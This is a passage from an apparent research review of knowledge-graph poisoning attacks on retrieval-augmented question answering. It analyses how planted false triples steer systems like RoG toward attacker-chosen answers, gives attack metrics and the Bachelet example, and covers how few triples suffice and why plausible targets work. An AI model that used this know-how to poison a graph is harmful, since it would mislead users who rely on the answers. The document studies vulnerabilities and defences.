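Zhao and colleagues attribute GCR's smaller losses to its use of one model to propose candidates and another to select the answers. The GCR paper gives some support for this. When Luo and colleagues removed the second model, precision on WebQSP fell from 80.0% to 58.0%, while recall fell only from 76.9% to 70.1%. The graph in that test was not poisoned, so the second model evidently rejects many wrong candidates even without an attack. But GCR also passes on only ten paths, while RoG passes on every path that matches its plan, so some false paths may never have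 reached GCR's second model. Zhao and colleagues measured how often RoG and SubgraphRAG retrieved false triples, but not how often GCR did, so there is no way to tell how much each difference contributed.

G-Retriever may be harder to poison partly because it makes less use of the graph. In Li and colleagues' tests on WebQSP, it found only 29% of the triples on the shortest paths between topic entities and correct answers, compared with 71% for RoG and 88% for SubgraphRAG. The attack imitates those paths, so a retriever that misses most of the true ones may also miss the false ones. The soft prompt could still play a part, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but they did not test either explanation.

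### False answers join the true ones

RoG's exact match on WebQSP fell by 81% in relative terms. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupted about 81% of the questions RoG had previously answered correctly. This is true only if "correctly" means an exact match, which a single additional wrong answer can break. The Hit score is more informative here because it measures the share of questions for which RoG gave at least one correct answer. It fell from 85.87% to 75.61% on the poisoned graph.

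Precision fell from 74.00% to 34.16%, much further than recall, which fell from 76.06% to 63.86%. So RoG mostly kept its correct answers and added false ones.

The attack had a modest effect when judged by its formal objective, that no correct answer remains. On WebQSP, the share of questions meeting this condition rose from 14.1% to 24.4% for RoG, where the attacker had a copy of the planner and used 20 triples per question. It rose by four to five percentage points for the other three systems. On CWQ, it rose by 17 points for RoG, 5.0 for GCR and 5.8 for SubgraphRAG.

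Whether this makes the attack weak depends on how people use the answers. Someone who asks which country a film comes from and gets both the right country and a wrong one has been misled less than someone who gets only the wrong one. But someone who asks which drugs interact with another may be unable to tell which drugs on the list are false. F1 is probably the fairest single measure for such lists, because it penalises both false entries and missing correct ones.

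The choice of measure also changes which benchmark looks more vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues state that the systems suffer more on WebQSP, and suggest that this is partly because CWQ is harder and leaves less room for further losses. Precision, F1 and exact match do drop more on WebQSP, but Hit and recall drop more on CWQ in all three systems they tested on both benchmarks. RoG lost 12% of its Hit on WebQSP and 26% on CWQ, GCR lost 5% and 8%, and SubgraphRAG lost 5% and 10%.

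A likely reason is the number of correct answers. About half of the WebQSP questions have more than one, so the model can add a false answer and still give at least one true one. In CWQ, 71% of the questions have a single correct answer, and if the model omits it, Hit for that question falls to zero. Part of the loss on CWQ also comes from the random corruptions rather than from well-built paths.

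An attacker who only adds triples can't remove anything from the graph, so correct answers must disappear in some other way, which probably differs between the systems. SubgraphRAG passes on only 100 triples, so false ones can displace true ones. The same can happen among GCR's ten paths. RoG has no such limit, so it should still have retrieved the paths to the correct answers. These answers must have been lost later, either because the model preferred the false ones or because the longer list of paths no longer fit into the prompt.

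Errors in the benchmarks make the absolute scores less reliable. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports an audit of 100 WebQSP questions and 300 CWQ questions, in which only 52% and 49% of the answers, respectively, were judged correct. The problems included wrong answers and badly posed questions. The paper also criticises exact match for rejecting correct answers that are worded differently. The drops in the table are more reliable than the absolute scores, because the same errors affect the scores before and after the attack. Still, a target answer counted as wrong may occasionally be a true answer missing from the benchmark.

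### Measuring how often the chosen answers appear

F1 falls whether the system gives the attacker's answers or other wrong ones. The usual attack success rate, the share of questions on which a target answer appears, is the same whether that answer was the only one or one of ten. Zhao and colleagues therefore introduced three measures. For question i, P\_i is the set of answers the system gives and Â\_i is now the set of five target answers.

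- Attack-oriented precision (A-Precision) is the average share of target answers among the answers given, (1/|Q|) Σ\_i |P\_i ∩ Â\_i| / |P\_i|, where Q is the set of test questions.
- Attack-oriented Hits@1 (A-Hits@1) is the share of questions for which the first answer given is a target answer.
- Attack-oriented mean reciprocal rank (A-MRR) averages 1/rank, where the rank is the position of the first target answer in the list. It counts as 0 if no target answer appears.

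The table gives the results on the poisoned graphs in percent. The last column shows how many percentage points of ordinary precision the system lost, calculated from the scores above.

| | A-Precision | A-Hits@1 | A-MRR | Loss of precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoG, WebQSP | 49.66 | 42.75 | 56.34 | 39.84 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 13.52 | 14.43 | 18.11 | 8.04 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 12.96 | 15.01 | 16.58 | 11.50 |
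| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 27.02 | 18.86 | 26.61 | 18.88 |
| RoG, CWQ | 46.10 | 43.19 | 48.12 | 20.69 |
| GCR, CWQ | 18.41 | 19.09 | 21.51 | 5.51 |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 30.30 | 29.00 | 31.11 | 9.05 |

When RoG answered WebQSP questions, about half of the answers in an average list were the attacker's, a third were correct, and the remaining sixth were other errors. This is strong evidence that the planted paths steered the system toward the attacker's answers.

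Zhao and colleagues note that GCR and SubgraphRAG lose less accuracy on CWQ than on WebQSP but give more target answers. The last column suggests that target answers on CWQ often replace other wrong answers, which doesn't change F1. CWQ is difficult enough that the systems often fail without any attack. Target answers made up 30.3% of SubgraphRAG's answers on CWQ, but its precision fell by only 9.1 points, so most of these target answers can't have replaced correct ones.

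Some of the apparent steering could also be coincidence. GPT-4 picked target answers that are plausible mistakes, and a system may make the same mistakes on a clean graph. The published figures can't rule this out, because Zhao and colleagues report the three measures only for the poisoned graphs. Coincidence can't explain the drop in precision, so the doubt is minor for RoG on WebQSP, but for GCR on CWQ it concerns up to 13 of the 18 points.

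Two of the measures also depend on the order of the answers, which may mean little because SubgraphRAG's prompt asks for a list without asking the model to put the most likely answer first. All three measures count any of five target answers as a success. An attacker usually wants one specific answer, and the study doesn't show how often one chosen target would have appeared.

### The Michelle Bachelet question

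Zhao and colleagues give one full example, which shows how far the measures can diverge. The question, slightly garbled in the original, is which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile, to a government position. The benchmark lists Spanish, Aymara, Mapudungun, Rapa Nui and Puquina as correct answers. Puquina is extinct, which illustrates the problem with the labels. The target answers were Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Dutch.

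Before the attack, RoG retrieved a path from Bachelet through her nationality to Chile and from there to Spanish, and answered "Spanish". After the attack it retrieved seven paths:

| Nationality | Relation to the language | Language | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | languages spoken | German | No |
| Chile | languages spoken | Italian | No |
| Chile | languages spoken | Spanish | Yes |
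| Chile | official language | Portuguese | No |
| Chile | official language | French | No |
| Chile | official language | German | No |
| Chile | official language | Dutch | No |

Five of the six false paths use the true link from Bachelet to Chile and add a false language at the end. The sixth falsely gives Bachelet's nationality as German, then correctly links Germany to the German language. Germany is presumably one of the random bridges, although a fairly believable one.

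RoG then answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order. It ignored Portuguese and Dutch, even though their paths look just like the one for French. Three of its four answers were wrong. The measures judge this as follows:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Hits@1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
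| A-Precision | 0 | 0.75 |
| A-Hits@1 | 0 | 1 |
| A-MRR | 0 | 1 |

Hit, recall and exact match did not change. Exact match could not fall because it was already zero, as RoG had missed four of the five languages. F1 fell only moderately because the original answer, though precise, was so incomplete that F1 was already low. The attack succeeded completely by Hits@1 and two of the attack-oriented measures, but it failed by the formal objective because Spanish was still among the answers.

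Much of this depends on the order of the four words in RoG's answer. If RoG had given the same words with Spanish first and Italian second, Hits@1 would have stayed at 1, A-Hits@1 would have been 0 and A-MRR would have been 0.5. Precision and A-Precision would not have changed. They describe the damage best in this case because the answer was entirely correct before the attack and three quarters wrong after it.

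The published lists of paths from before and after the attack aren't quite consistent. In the first list, the path to Spanish ends with a relation for the countries in which people speak a language. The second list lacks that path, although the attack only adds triples and RoG should find every path that matches its plan. The second list has a different path to Spanish, which the attacker didn't add, so it should have been in the first list too. Perhaps the lists are excerpts. This discrepancy doesn't affect the scores above, which depend only on the answers.

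### Separate copies of the graph

Five of the false links in the Bachelet example are attached to Chile rather than to Bachelet, so in a shared graph they could mislead anyone who asks about the languages of Chile. The false nationality could affect other questions about Bachelet. An attacker might welcome these side effects, but they would also give people more chances to notice the false triples.

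The experiments couldn't show these effects because Zhao and colleagues inserted the triples into the small piece of Freebase prepared for each question, not into the complete graph. A false triple planted for one question therefore had no influence on the next. Putting all the WebQSP attacks into one graph would have added up to 32,560 false triples. That is about 0.4% of the 8.3 million triples in the reduced version of Freebase that Luo and colleagues built for RoG, and the false triples would be concentrated around the entities that people ask about.

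The prepared pieces also remove some uncertainty for the attacker. A deployed system has to identify the topic entity and select the part of the graph around it itself, and it might link the question to a different node or leave out the false triple. Leaving out the triple is probably a small risk when the system selects by distance, because this attack places its false links on short paths from the topic entity. It could happen more often when the system ranks the surroundings of a well-connected entity and keeps only a fraction of them. Nobody has measured how often it happens with this attack on the full graph.

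## Why a retrieved false triple is sometimes believed and sometimes ignored

A poisoned triple changes an answer only if the retriever selects it and the model then uses it, which is called adoption. The chance that an attack produces a target answer is therefore

P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved).

In the published tests, retrieval almost always succeeded. Adoption depended much more on the system, the model and the question.

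### How often each step succeeds

Zhao and colleagues measured retrieval and answering separately for RoG and SubgraphRAG. For more than 90% of the attacked questions, the system retrieved at least one false triple that could lead to a target answer. Among those questions, SubgraphRAG gave a target answer only about half the time on CWQ. RoG was easier to mislead. Its A-MRR on WebQSP, an average in which each question scores at most 1, was 56.34%, so RoG must have given a target answer on at least 56% of all questions.

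The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the attacker needed only one of up to 20 false triples per question to be retrieved, and the search started close to the right entity. The measure also counts retrieving one false triple the same as retrieving all 20, although 20 are probably harder for a model to dismiss.

Zhao and colleagues describe adoption as polarised, meaning that the model either rejects the false content entirely or lets it dominate the answer. The published scores allow a rough check for SubgraphRAG on CWQ. Target answers appeared on about 45% to 50% of questions and made up 30.3% of its answers, averaged over all questions. Where they appeared, they therefore made up roughly 60% to 67% of the answers on average, which is a large share but well short of all of them.

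Some of this polarisation comes from the questions. Most CWQ questions have a single correct answer, and if a system gives only one answer, the attacker's share is either 0% or 100%. Questions with several answers can produce a mixed result, as on the Michelle Bachelet question, where RoG adopted only three of the five planted languages. Zhao and colleagues conclude from this example that models have implicit preferences among retrieved facts, but don't explain those preferences.

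### Why retrievers can't recognise a false triple

Retrievers select triples for relevance to the question, and a well-made false triple is relevant. In the baseball example, the false link from the Cardinals to Fenway Park matches RoG's plan just as well as the true link to Busch Stadium does. SubgraphRAG's scorer receives the same question, head and relation for both links, and both stadiums are two hops from the topic entity. Only the tail embeddings differ, and both represent baseball stadiums. G-Retriever compares names and relation labels with the question, which doesn't test whether the link between them is real.

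Training doesn't solve this problem. SubgraphRAG's scorer learns from paths in a graph that its developers assume to be true. Its training examples include many triples that don't help answer a question, but no false triples that would help if they were true. To judge whether a triple is true, a system needs something beyond the triple and the question, such as the triple's provenance, a second source or the model's own knowledge.

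Better relevance scoring can make the problem worse. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 4,028 Wikidata questions, each with several versions of the same small graph. The clean version contains the correct answer and the path to it. The swapped version replaces the correct answer with a different entity, so the graph supports a false answer. The broken version is missing a link on the path. The model, Qwen3.5-35B, chose among four options: the true answer, the false answer from the swapped graph, another wrong answer, and a statement that the information was insufficient.

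Pham and colleagues then trained a small network to mark the facts that matter most for a question, and gave these marks to the model along with the unchanged graph. Accuracy with the clean graph rose from 62.76% to 69.02%. With the swapped graph, the model chose the false answer 7.55 percentage points more often. They count this as an improvement because their test rewards following the supplied graph, but it is a drawback if the graph might be poisoned.

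They also added a check that makes the system abstain if the graph as a whole doesn't seem to support an answer. The check raised accuracy on the broken graphs from 55.41% to 67.85%, but it didn't undo the increase in false answers on the swapped graphs. A completed false path supports its answer as fully as a true path, so a test for missing links can't catch it.

### Are better graph reasoners easier to mislead?

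If the retriever returns the false triples, the choice of language model should matter. Zhao and colleagues gave six models the same paths retrieved by RoG, with and without poisoning. They conclude that models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoned graphs. The table shows each model's F1 on the original graph and the share of that score it lost in the attack.

| Final model | F1, original graph | F1 lost | Hits@1 lost | Exact match lost |
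| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoG's fine-tuned model | 70.34 | 46% | 39% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 61.33 | 39% | 47% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 57.69 | 43% | 44% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.51 | 36% | 44% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.20 | 41% | 15% | 78% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 41.00 | 44% | 42% | 97% |

(The paper gives Llama 2's loss of Hits@1 as 44.48%, but the scores beside it imply 42.5%.)

The claim is true of RoG's model when measured by F1. That model had the highest F1 on the original graph and lost the most, both in points and in relative terms. But Llama 2, the weakest model, lost almost as large a share of its F1, and GPT-4, the second best, lost less than four of the other models did. By Hits@1, GPT-4 had the largest relative loss and RoG's model the second smallest. By exact match, Llama 2 did worst, falling from 7.49% to 0.25%.

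The stronger models tend to lose more F1 in absolute points, but they also start from higher scores. RoG's model still had the highest F1 and Hits@1 of the six after the attack. Zhao and colleagues call the differences in robustness marginal.

The most useful comparison is between RoG's model and Llama 2 Chat, because RoG's model is a fine-tuned Llama 2 of the same size. Fine-tuning on graph questions raised F1 on the original graph by 29 points, but the relative loss from poisoning barely changed (46% compared with 44%). These results therefore give little evidence that being better at reading graphs makes a model more vulnerable to false triples. The models are old, and the test covers only one retriever.

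Stronger models seem to cope better with irrelevant triples, judging by a test in *SKA-Bench* (2025) that gave four models contexts of a fixed length with varying amounts of irrelevant material. This doesn't contradict the results above, because a model only has to understand the question to ignore an off-topic triple, but to reject a false triple that is on topic, it has to know or suspect that the triple is false.

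### Why GCR held up better than RoG

Zhao and colleagues attribute GCR's smaller losses to the general-purpose model that makes its final choice. If they are right, the same model should also protect RoG. Their results allow a partial test of this, which they don't discuss, because the table above includes that model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with RoG's paths as input. RoG's relative loss of F1 fell from 46% to 36% with this model, which closes only about a quarter of the gap to GCR's 10%. Its losses of Hits@1 and exact match grew, from 39% to 44% and from 81% to 88%, whereas GCR lost only 12% and 22%.

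Most of GCR's advantage therefore probably arises before the final model reads anything. One likely reason is its limit of ten paths.

Another possible explanation is that GCR's path-writing model writes entity names as well as relations. After "1946 World Series → championships → St. Louis Cardinals → arena →", the prefix tree allows both Busch Stadium and Fenway Park, and the model's probabilities determine which path ranks higher. If the model learned in training that the Cardinals play at Busch Stadium, the true path has an advantage. RoG's planner never chooses between entities, so it can't favor the true path in this way. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, GCR should lose much of its advantage on facts that its path-writing model never learned.

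### When the graph contradicts what the model knows

A model that can already answer a question correctly can detect that a false triple conflicts with its answer and keep that answer. Comparing the clean and swapped graphs in GRACE shows how much this helps, because the question and its four options stay the same. When the model always received the graph, it chose the false answer on 42.38% of questions with the swapped version, compared with the true answer on 60.90% with the clean version.

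Some of the 42% must come from guessing rather than from adopting the false triple, since the false answer was one of only four options. The figure also comes from a harsher condition than the attack by Zhao and colleagues, because the correct answer was no longer in the graph.

Pham and colleagues also tried a classifier that looked only at the question and withheld the graph if it predicted that the model could answer from memory. It withheld the graph on 68% of questions. The share of false answers with the swapped graphs fell from 42.38% to 32.72%, while accuracy with the clean graphs fell only from 60.90% to 59.53%. They present the drop in false answers as a failure, since the system missed evidence that should have overridden its memory, but it would be a benefit under attack. The model chose the false answer on 32.72% of questions but saw the graph on only 31.58%, which confirms that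 it guessed some false answers without seeing the graph.

Models seem much more likely to believe a falsehood when it is plausible, although the best evidence comes from text rather than triples. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified facts that each model asserted consistently however they worded the question. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with or contradicted one of these facts, and told it to answer only from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with the fact, 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible, and 33.7% when it was plausible, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

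The plausible contradictions came from datasets of questions on which real sources disagree, while GPT-4o produced the implausible ones by rewriting passages. GPT-5.2 may therefore sometimes have been correct to change its answer when given a plausible contradiction, so these results don't show that plausible lies easily fool it. Still, the 38-point difference supports Zhao and colleagues' practice of choosing target answers that are wrong but believable. In future work, they plan to insert triples that fit better with the model's existing knowledge, so that it adopts more of them.

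Smaller models are easier to mislead. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test in which small models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families read misleading passages. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted entity, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct. With correct passages, the same models answered between 53.3% and 72.8% of these questions exactly right. Those scores don't show how many questions the models could answer without a passage, so the 4.3% may partly reflect a lack of knowledge rather than misleading passages overriding it.

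No fixed part of a language model seems to determine whether it answers from memory or from the evidence it is given. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested Gemma 2B, a small open model, with false statements about capital cities. They switched off attention heads, the components that combine information from different words in the input. Switching off any one of four heads made the model more likely to repeat a single false sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the falsehood, switching off two of those four heads made the model less likely to repeat it. The same head can therefore shift the answer towards memory in one prompt and towards the supplied evidence in another. This makes it hard to predict from a model's design whether it will adopt a given triple, though the finding comes from a model far smaller than those in most current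 systems.

### Telling the model to use only the supplied facts

KG-RAG prompts often instruct the model to answer using only the supplied facts. This is meant to prevent made-up answers, but following the instruction also means setting aside the knowledge the model would need to reject a false triple.

Canedo's experiments from September 2026 show that models largely obey an instruction to answer only from the facts in the prompt. When the prompt contained no facts, the six models scored an F1 (the word overlap between the given and correct answers) of 0.035 under this instruction and 0.019 under a reworded version, compared with 0.299 when the prompt simply told them to answer as well as they could. The models evidently withheld many answers they knew.

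Obedience also explains the score of 0.005 with an unrelated subgraph under the same restriction. An unrelated subgraph generally contains no answer to the question, so a model that follows the instruction should decline. Canedo attributes the low score to this, so it does not show that the wrong graph fooled the models. A poisoned subgraph does contain an answer, and the same instruction would require the model to give that false answer, which is much worse than declining.

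Even when the models could also use their own knowledge, they averaged 0.231 with the wrong subgraph, which is 0.068 below their average without any graph. This suggests that unrelated facts keep models from using some of what they know. Scores varied widely between models. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini did better with the wrong subgraph than with none (0.387 compared with 0.334 for GPT-5), while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with it.

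Three features of the study limit what it can show about poisoning:

- Canedo swapped subgraphs and did not attack them. The swap removed the true evidence and added unrelated evidence at the same time, and nobody chose the new triples to contradict the correct answer.
- The prompts did not fully match. The test without a graph used a different instruction from the test with the wrong subgraph, and Canedo acknowledges that this could account for some or all of the 0.068.
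- The cost of the restriction when the subgraph is correct remains unknown. The restricted prompt also demanded a fixed answer format, and depending on how the scoring program read free-form answers, the restriction either lowered F1 by 0.045 or raised it by 0.039.

Canedo found that irrelevant triples do no harm while the path to the answer remains in the prompt. This also held for the 48 questions that the models could not answer without a graph, so it doesn't depend on memory. But it doesn't show that poisoned triples are harmless, because a poisoned triple, unlike an irrelevant one, offers a competing answer, and can do so while the true path is still in the prompt.

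Instructions have less effect when the evidence directly contradicts the model's knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze also told models to rely only on the passage, but the models still drew on memory. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. Telling a model to use only the supplied facts therefore weakens its resistance to false ones without removing it. The remaining resistance is probably strongest against absurd claims, which a careful attacker would avoid.

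The closest test of instructing models to trust triples asked them to rewrite the triples as sentences, not to answer questions. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) took true triples about Czech and Slovak topics and made false versions by replacing entities with random ones of the same type. Nine open models then turned the triples into sentences, which were scored from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the input. Sentences from false triples scored only 0.049 lower than those from true ones. An explicit instruction to treat every triple as authoritative changed the average score by 0.012. It had little effect because the models were already passing on nearly all of the false facts.

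The nine models were also poor at recognising false triples when asked to. The best, gpt-oss-120b, correctly classified 54.2% of triples as true, false or fictional, compared with about 33% for guessing. Two small Gemma models labelled more than 90% of the triples as true, although only 36% were. Kochelka and colleagues chose local topics because models know less about them, so the models would probably have done better with famous facts.

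Even so, false triples occasionally failed. When one dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, against its instructions. A model is more likely to accept a false triple when rewriting than when answering questions, because it has no competing answer to choose from. But a system that uses a model to summarise retrieved triples before answering would include a similar step.

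### Facts that the model cannot check

A model's memory can protect it from a false triple only if the model has learned the correct fact. Canedo's average score with the wrong subgraph was 0.231, but the score was 0.551 on questions that a model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. Nearly all of the apparent resilience therefore came from questions for which the system didn't need the graph.

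This matters most for private graphs, such as a company's records of its suppliers or a hospital's data on its patients. People build these graphs because general models don't know the facts in them, so the models have little basis for rejecting a false triple.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested the extreme case with a graph of invented drugs, diseases and symptoms. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2, answered multiple-choice questions about it. They scored between 21% and 23% without the graph, slightly below chance, and between 98.7% and 100% with it. In a related test with 24 textbook facts about real diseases, all four scored 100% with or without a graph.

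Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, whose email addresses belong to the company behind the graph database they used, present this as a reason to connect models to private data, but it is also a warning. The models accepted almost all the invented medical facts because nothing they had learned contradicted them. That lack of prior knowledge is also why a private graph helps, so the benefit comes with exposure to false triples. In this test, a stronger model was no less likely to accept the invented facts than a weak one.

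However, the experiment did not include an attack, and the graph contained no contradictory triples. In a poisoned private graph, the true triple would usually still be present, and the model would have no way to check which answer was correct. It might give both, or prefer one because of its position in the prompt or because it sounds more typical. The model would then adopt the false triple less reliably than the near-perfect scores suggest, but it would still be guessing, and an attacker could add enough false triples to outnumber the true one.

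A model can sometimes judge a fact that it never learned. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also asked about 13 drugs approved in the United States in 2026, most of them too recent for the models to have seen in training. Without the graph, the models still identified the right drug for a condition about 84% of the time, apparently because drug names follow conventions. Names ending in "-penem", for example, belong to a class of antibiotics. A false triple that listed such a drug as a treatment for high blood pressure might therefore look wrong even to a model that had never encountered the drug. Not every drug name is this informative. One of the 13, pivekimab sunirine, has a name that gives no hint of the rare blood cancer it treats, and the models got it right in only one of 12 attempts without the graph. Names in a private graph can also give clues, but customer numbers, part codes and most people's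 names reveal very little.

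## How many false triples are needed

An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question may need only one false triple. Researchers trying to make a whole film graph useless added nearly two false triples for every true one. Neither figure is a proven minimum, because the published experiments mostly allowed the attacker plenty of false triples and did not search for the smallest number that works.

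### Two, four or six triples per target answer

Zhao and colleagues got their main results from attacks that used four triples for each of five target answers, or 20 per question. On WebQSP, they also tried two and six triples per answer, or 10 and 30 per question. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Triples per question | RoG F1 | RoG Hits@1 | RoG exact match | RoG A-Precision | GCR F1 | GCR Hits@1 | GCR exact match | GCR A-Precision |
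| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70.3 | 79.6 | 45.8 | – | 71.1 | 78.5 | 44.3 | – |
| 10 | 43.1 | 54.6 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 36.2 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 48.5 | 8.8 | 49.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 36.3 | 46.9 | 8.7 | 48.5 | 63.9 | 68.5 | 34.8 | 13.3 |

The first ten false triples caused most of the drop in F1. They lowered RoG's F1 by 27 points, and the next 20 lowered it by seven more. GCR's F1 fell by 5.6 points after the first ten and by another 1.6 after the rest.

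Zhao and colleagues explain the plateau after four triples per answer by noting that RoG by then gives hardly any exactly correct answers, so its score can't fall much further. This accounts for exact match, but F1 and Hits@1 could still have dropped a lot. It also doesn't explain why GCR's accuracy stopped falling when most of it remained.

A more likely reason is that the additional triples lead to the same five target answers. Once the system has retrieved one path to Fenway Park, a second adds little. The attack may also run out of good places for new links. On a one-hop path, it can link the topic entity to a target answer only once per relation, and about two thirds of WebQSP questions take one hop. Further triples need a less suitable relation or a random bridge. Zhao and colleagues tested neither explanation.

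They also suggest that extra triples mainly move the target answers higher up the list, but the evidence for this is weak. When the number of triples increased from 20 to 30, the share of questions on which RoG's first answer was a target answer rose from 42.8% to 43.5%, a difference of about 11 of the 1,628 questions. For GCR, the share fell from 14.4% to 14.2%.

The smallest attack the study measured used ten triples, and any of five wrong answers counted as a success. The *Manchester by the Sea* example needs only one new link, but it is an illustration, and the study has no success rate for attacks of that size.

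### Half a percent of what?

Twenty triples can be a tiny or a very large share, depending on the denominator:

| Compared with | Size | Share that is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of Freebase | about 126 million triples | 0.000016% |
| The average WebQSP question's piece of Freebase | 4,228 triples | 0.5% |
| SubgraphRAG's selection | 100 triples | up to 20% |
| RoG's paths for the Michelle Bachelet question | 7 paths | 86% |

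The share of false triples in the full graph matters to someone checking the whole graph. A reviewer who drew 1,000 triples at random from Freebase would have about a 1 in 6,300 chance of finding any of the 20 false ones.

The 0.5% figure measures how much the attacker has to change around one entity, so it is the right figure for a maintainer who watches that entity or a detector that searches its surroundings. It also applies to the retriever, which has to discard nearly everything. SubgraphRAG keeps fewer than 3% of the triples it scores, and the attacker designs the false triples to be among those it keeps.

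Whether the model adopts a false answer depends on the last two rows, because the model reads only what the retriever passes on. GCR passes on ten paths, and in principle all of them could be false. The attack changes only 0.5% of the graph, but the attacker can control a far larger share of the model's evidence.

### What makes a false answer cheap

For each reasoning path, an attacker needs one triple for every link that the graph lacks. A path p therefore requires |p \ T| triples, where T is the set of triples already in the graph.

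A longer path therefore does not necessarily require more false triples. The two-hop path to Fenway Park needs only one, and it can be either link. The attacker could also record the Boston Red Sox as the winners of the 1946 World Series, and the graph's true link from the Red Sox to Fenway Park would then complete the path. A longer path gives the attacker more places to put a single false link, but also more relations to guess correctly. The number of false triples rises only when no true link fits and the attack needs a random bridge.

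True triples in the graph compete with the attacker's false ones. Dell'Oro (2026), in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, removed this competition by replacing the answer entities in WebQSP's graphs with false ones. The study tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, using RoG, GCR or Think-on-Graph to find the paths. The models still followed the altered graph only part of the time, and less often as the replacements became more absurd, so adding more triples can't fully make up for an implausible answer.

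GCR followed the altered graphs more closely than RoG did in Dell'Oro's tests, although it had resisted Zhao and colleagues' attack better. GCR may have resisted that attack by selecting the true path over the false one, which is impossible once the answer is replaced because no true path remains. The studies used different final models, so this explanation is tentative.

An attacker can also do harm by adding clutter. In *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration*, Guo, Shomer and colleagues (2025) tested a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model with the retrieval methods RoG and GNN-RAG, without any attack on the graph. F1 first rose and then fell as the number of retrieved paths grew. Some of the decline may come from question difficulty, because entities with many links tend to produce both more paths and harder questions.

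### Relations with one value and relations with many

The effect a single false triple can have depends partly on whether a relation allows several values, such as a country's languages, or only one, such as a person's place of birth.

When a relation allows several values, a false value doesn't contradict the true ones. RoG, for example, added Italian to the languages of Chile and kept Spanish. One triple is often enough to add a false item to a model's answer, but adding triples, however many, doesn't force the model to drop the true items.

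When a relation allows only one value, as birthplace does, a false triple conflicts with the true one. The attack succeeds completely if the model gives only the false birthplace, but the model may instead give the true one, give both or decline to answer. Entering the same triple twice doesn't strengthen the claim, so any further support has to come from other relations, such as a false link to a hospital in the target city. Adding several different false birthplaces would only make the conflict more obvious.

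A rule that a relation allows only one value helps a model detect a conflict between triples but not resolve it. If a graph gives both 1997 and 2005 as a film's release year, the rule shows that one of them is wrong. Choosing the correct year requires information about the film or the source of each triple.

Zhao and colleagues do not report results by type of relation. Hit drops more on CWQ than on WebQSP, as expected, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

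### Random errors need far larger numbers

The choice of triples matters much more than the number. On WebQSP, 10 well-placed triples lowered RoG's F1 by about nine times as much as 20 random corruptions did, and GCR's by nearly six times as much.

Random damage is inefficient because true paths often survive it. If someone corrupts a fraction p of a graph's links at random, a true path of l hops survives with probability (1 − p)^l. A two-hop path survives 99% of the time when p is 0.5%, and a quarter of the time even when p is 50%. An answer may also have more than one path.

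Sui, He and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of damage in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* Their benchmark, OKGQA, contains open-ended questions, such as why Richard Nixon resigned, which models answer in a paragraph using DBpedia, a graph derived from Wikipedia. They corrupted the graph by altering or deleting randomly chosen links, with methods based on those of Raman and colleagues.

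The main measure was the share of an answer's factual claims that Wikipedia supports. An intact graph raised GPT-4o's share from 55% to between 73% and 76%, depending on whether the model received triples, paths or a connected subgraph. With triples or paths, answers became less accurate than those from a model reasoning without a graph only when about half the links were corrupt. Replacing relations with similar but incorrect ones did more harm, and Sui and colleagues put the threshold for that kind of corruption at about 40%. Connected subgraphs withstood corruption better at every level tested.

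A source like Wikidata is unlikely to be half wrong, so it is reasonable to infer that graphs remain useful in practice despite accidental errors. That inference does not extend to an attack that changes 0.5% of the links around one entity.

The hundredfold gap between 0.5% and 50% is only a rough comparison, though. Sui and colleagues' threshold is the point where the graph stops helping, while Zhao and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell. A paragraph also draws on many facts, so one false link spoils a smaller part of it.

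Untargeted errors can still ruin a graph if there are enough of them. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, had five models build graphs from the same documents. On the benchmark HotpotQA, LightRAG reached an F1 of 28.2% with the graph built by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but only 4.8% with the one built by the small model Qwen 3 1.7B. The graphs were also missing links and details, so false triples, such as relations pointing the wrong way, explain only part of the difference.

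### Spoiling a whole graph on purpose

An attacker who wants every answer to be unreliable can't build a path for each question in advance. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Making Theft Useless*, worked out how to do this for a benign purpose. Their system, AURA, lets the owner of a private graph fill it with false facts so that a stolen copy is worthless, while the owner can filter them out with a secret key. It works in four steps:

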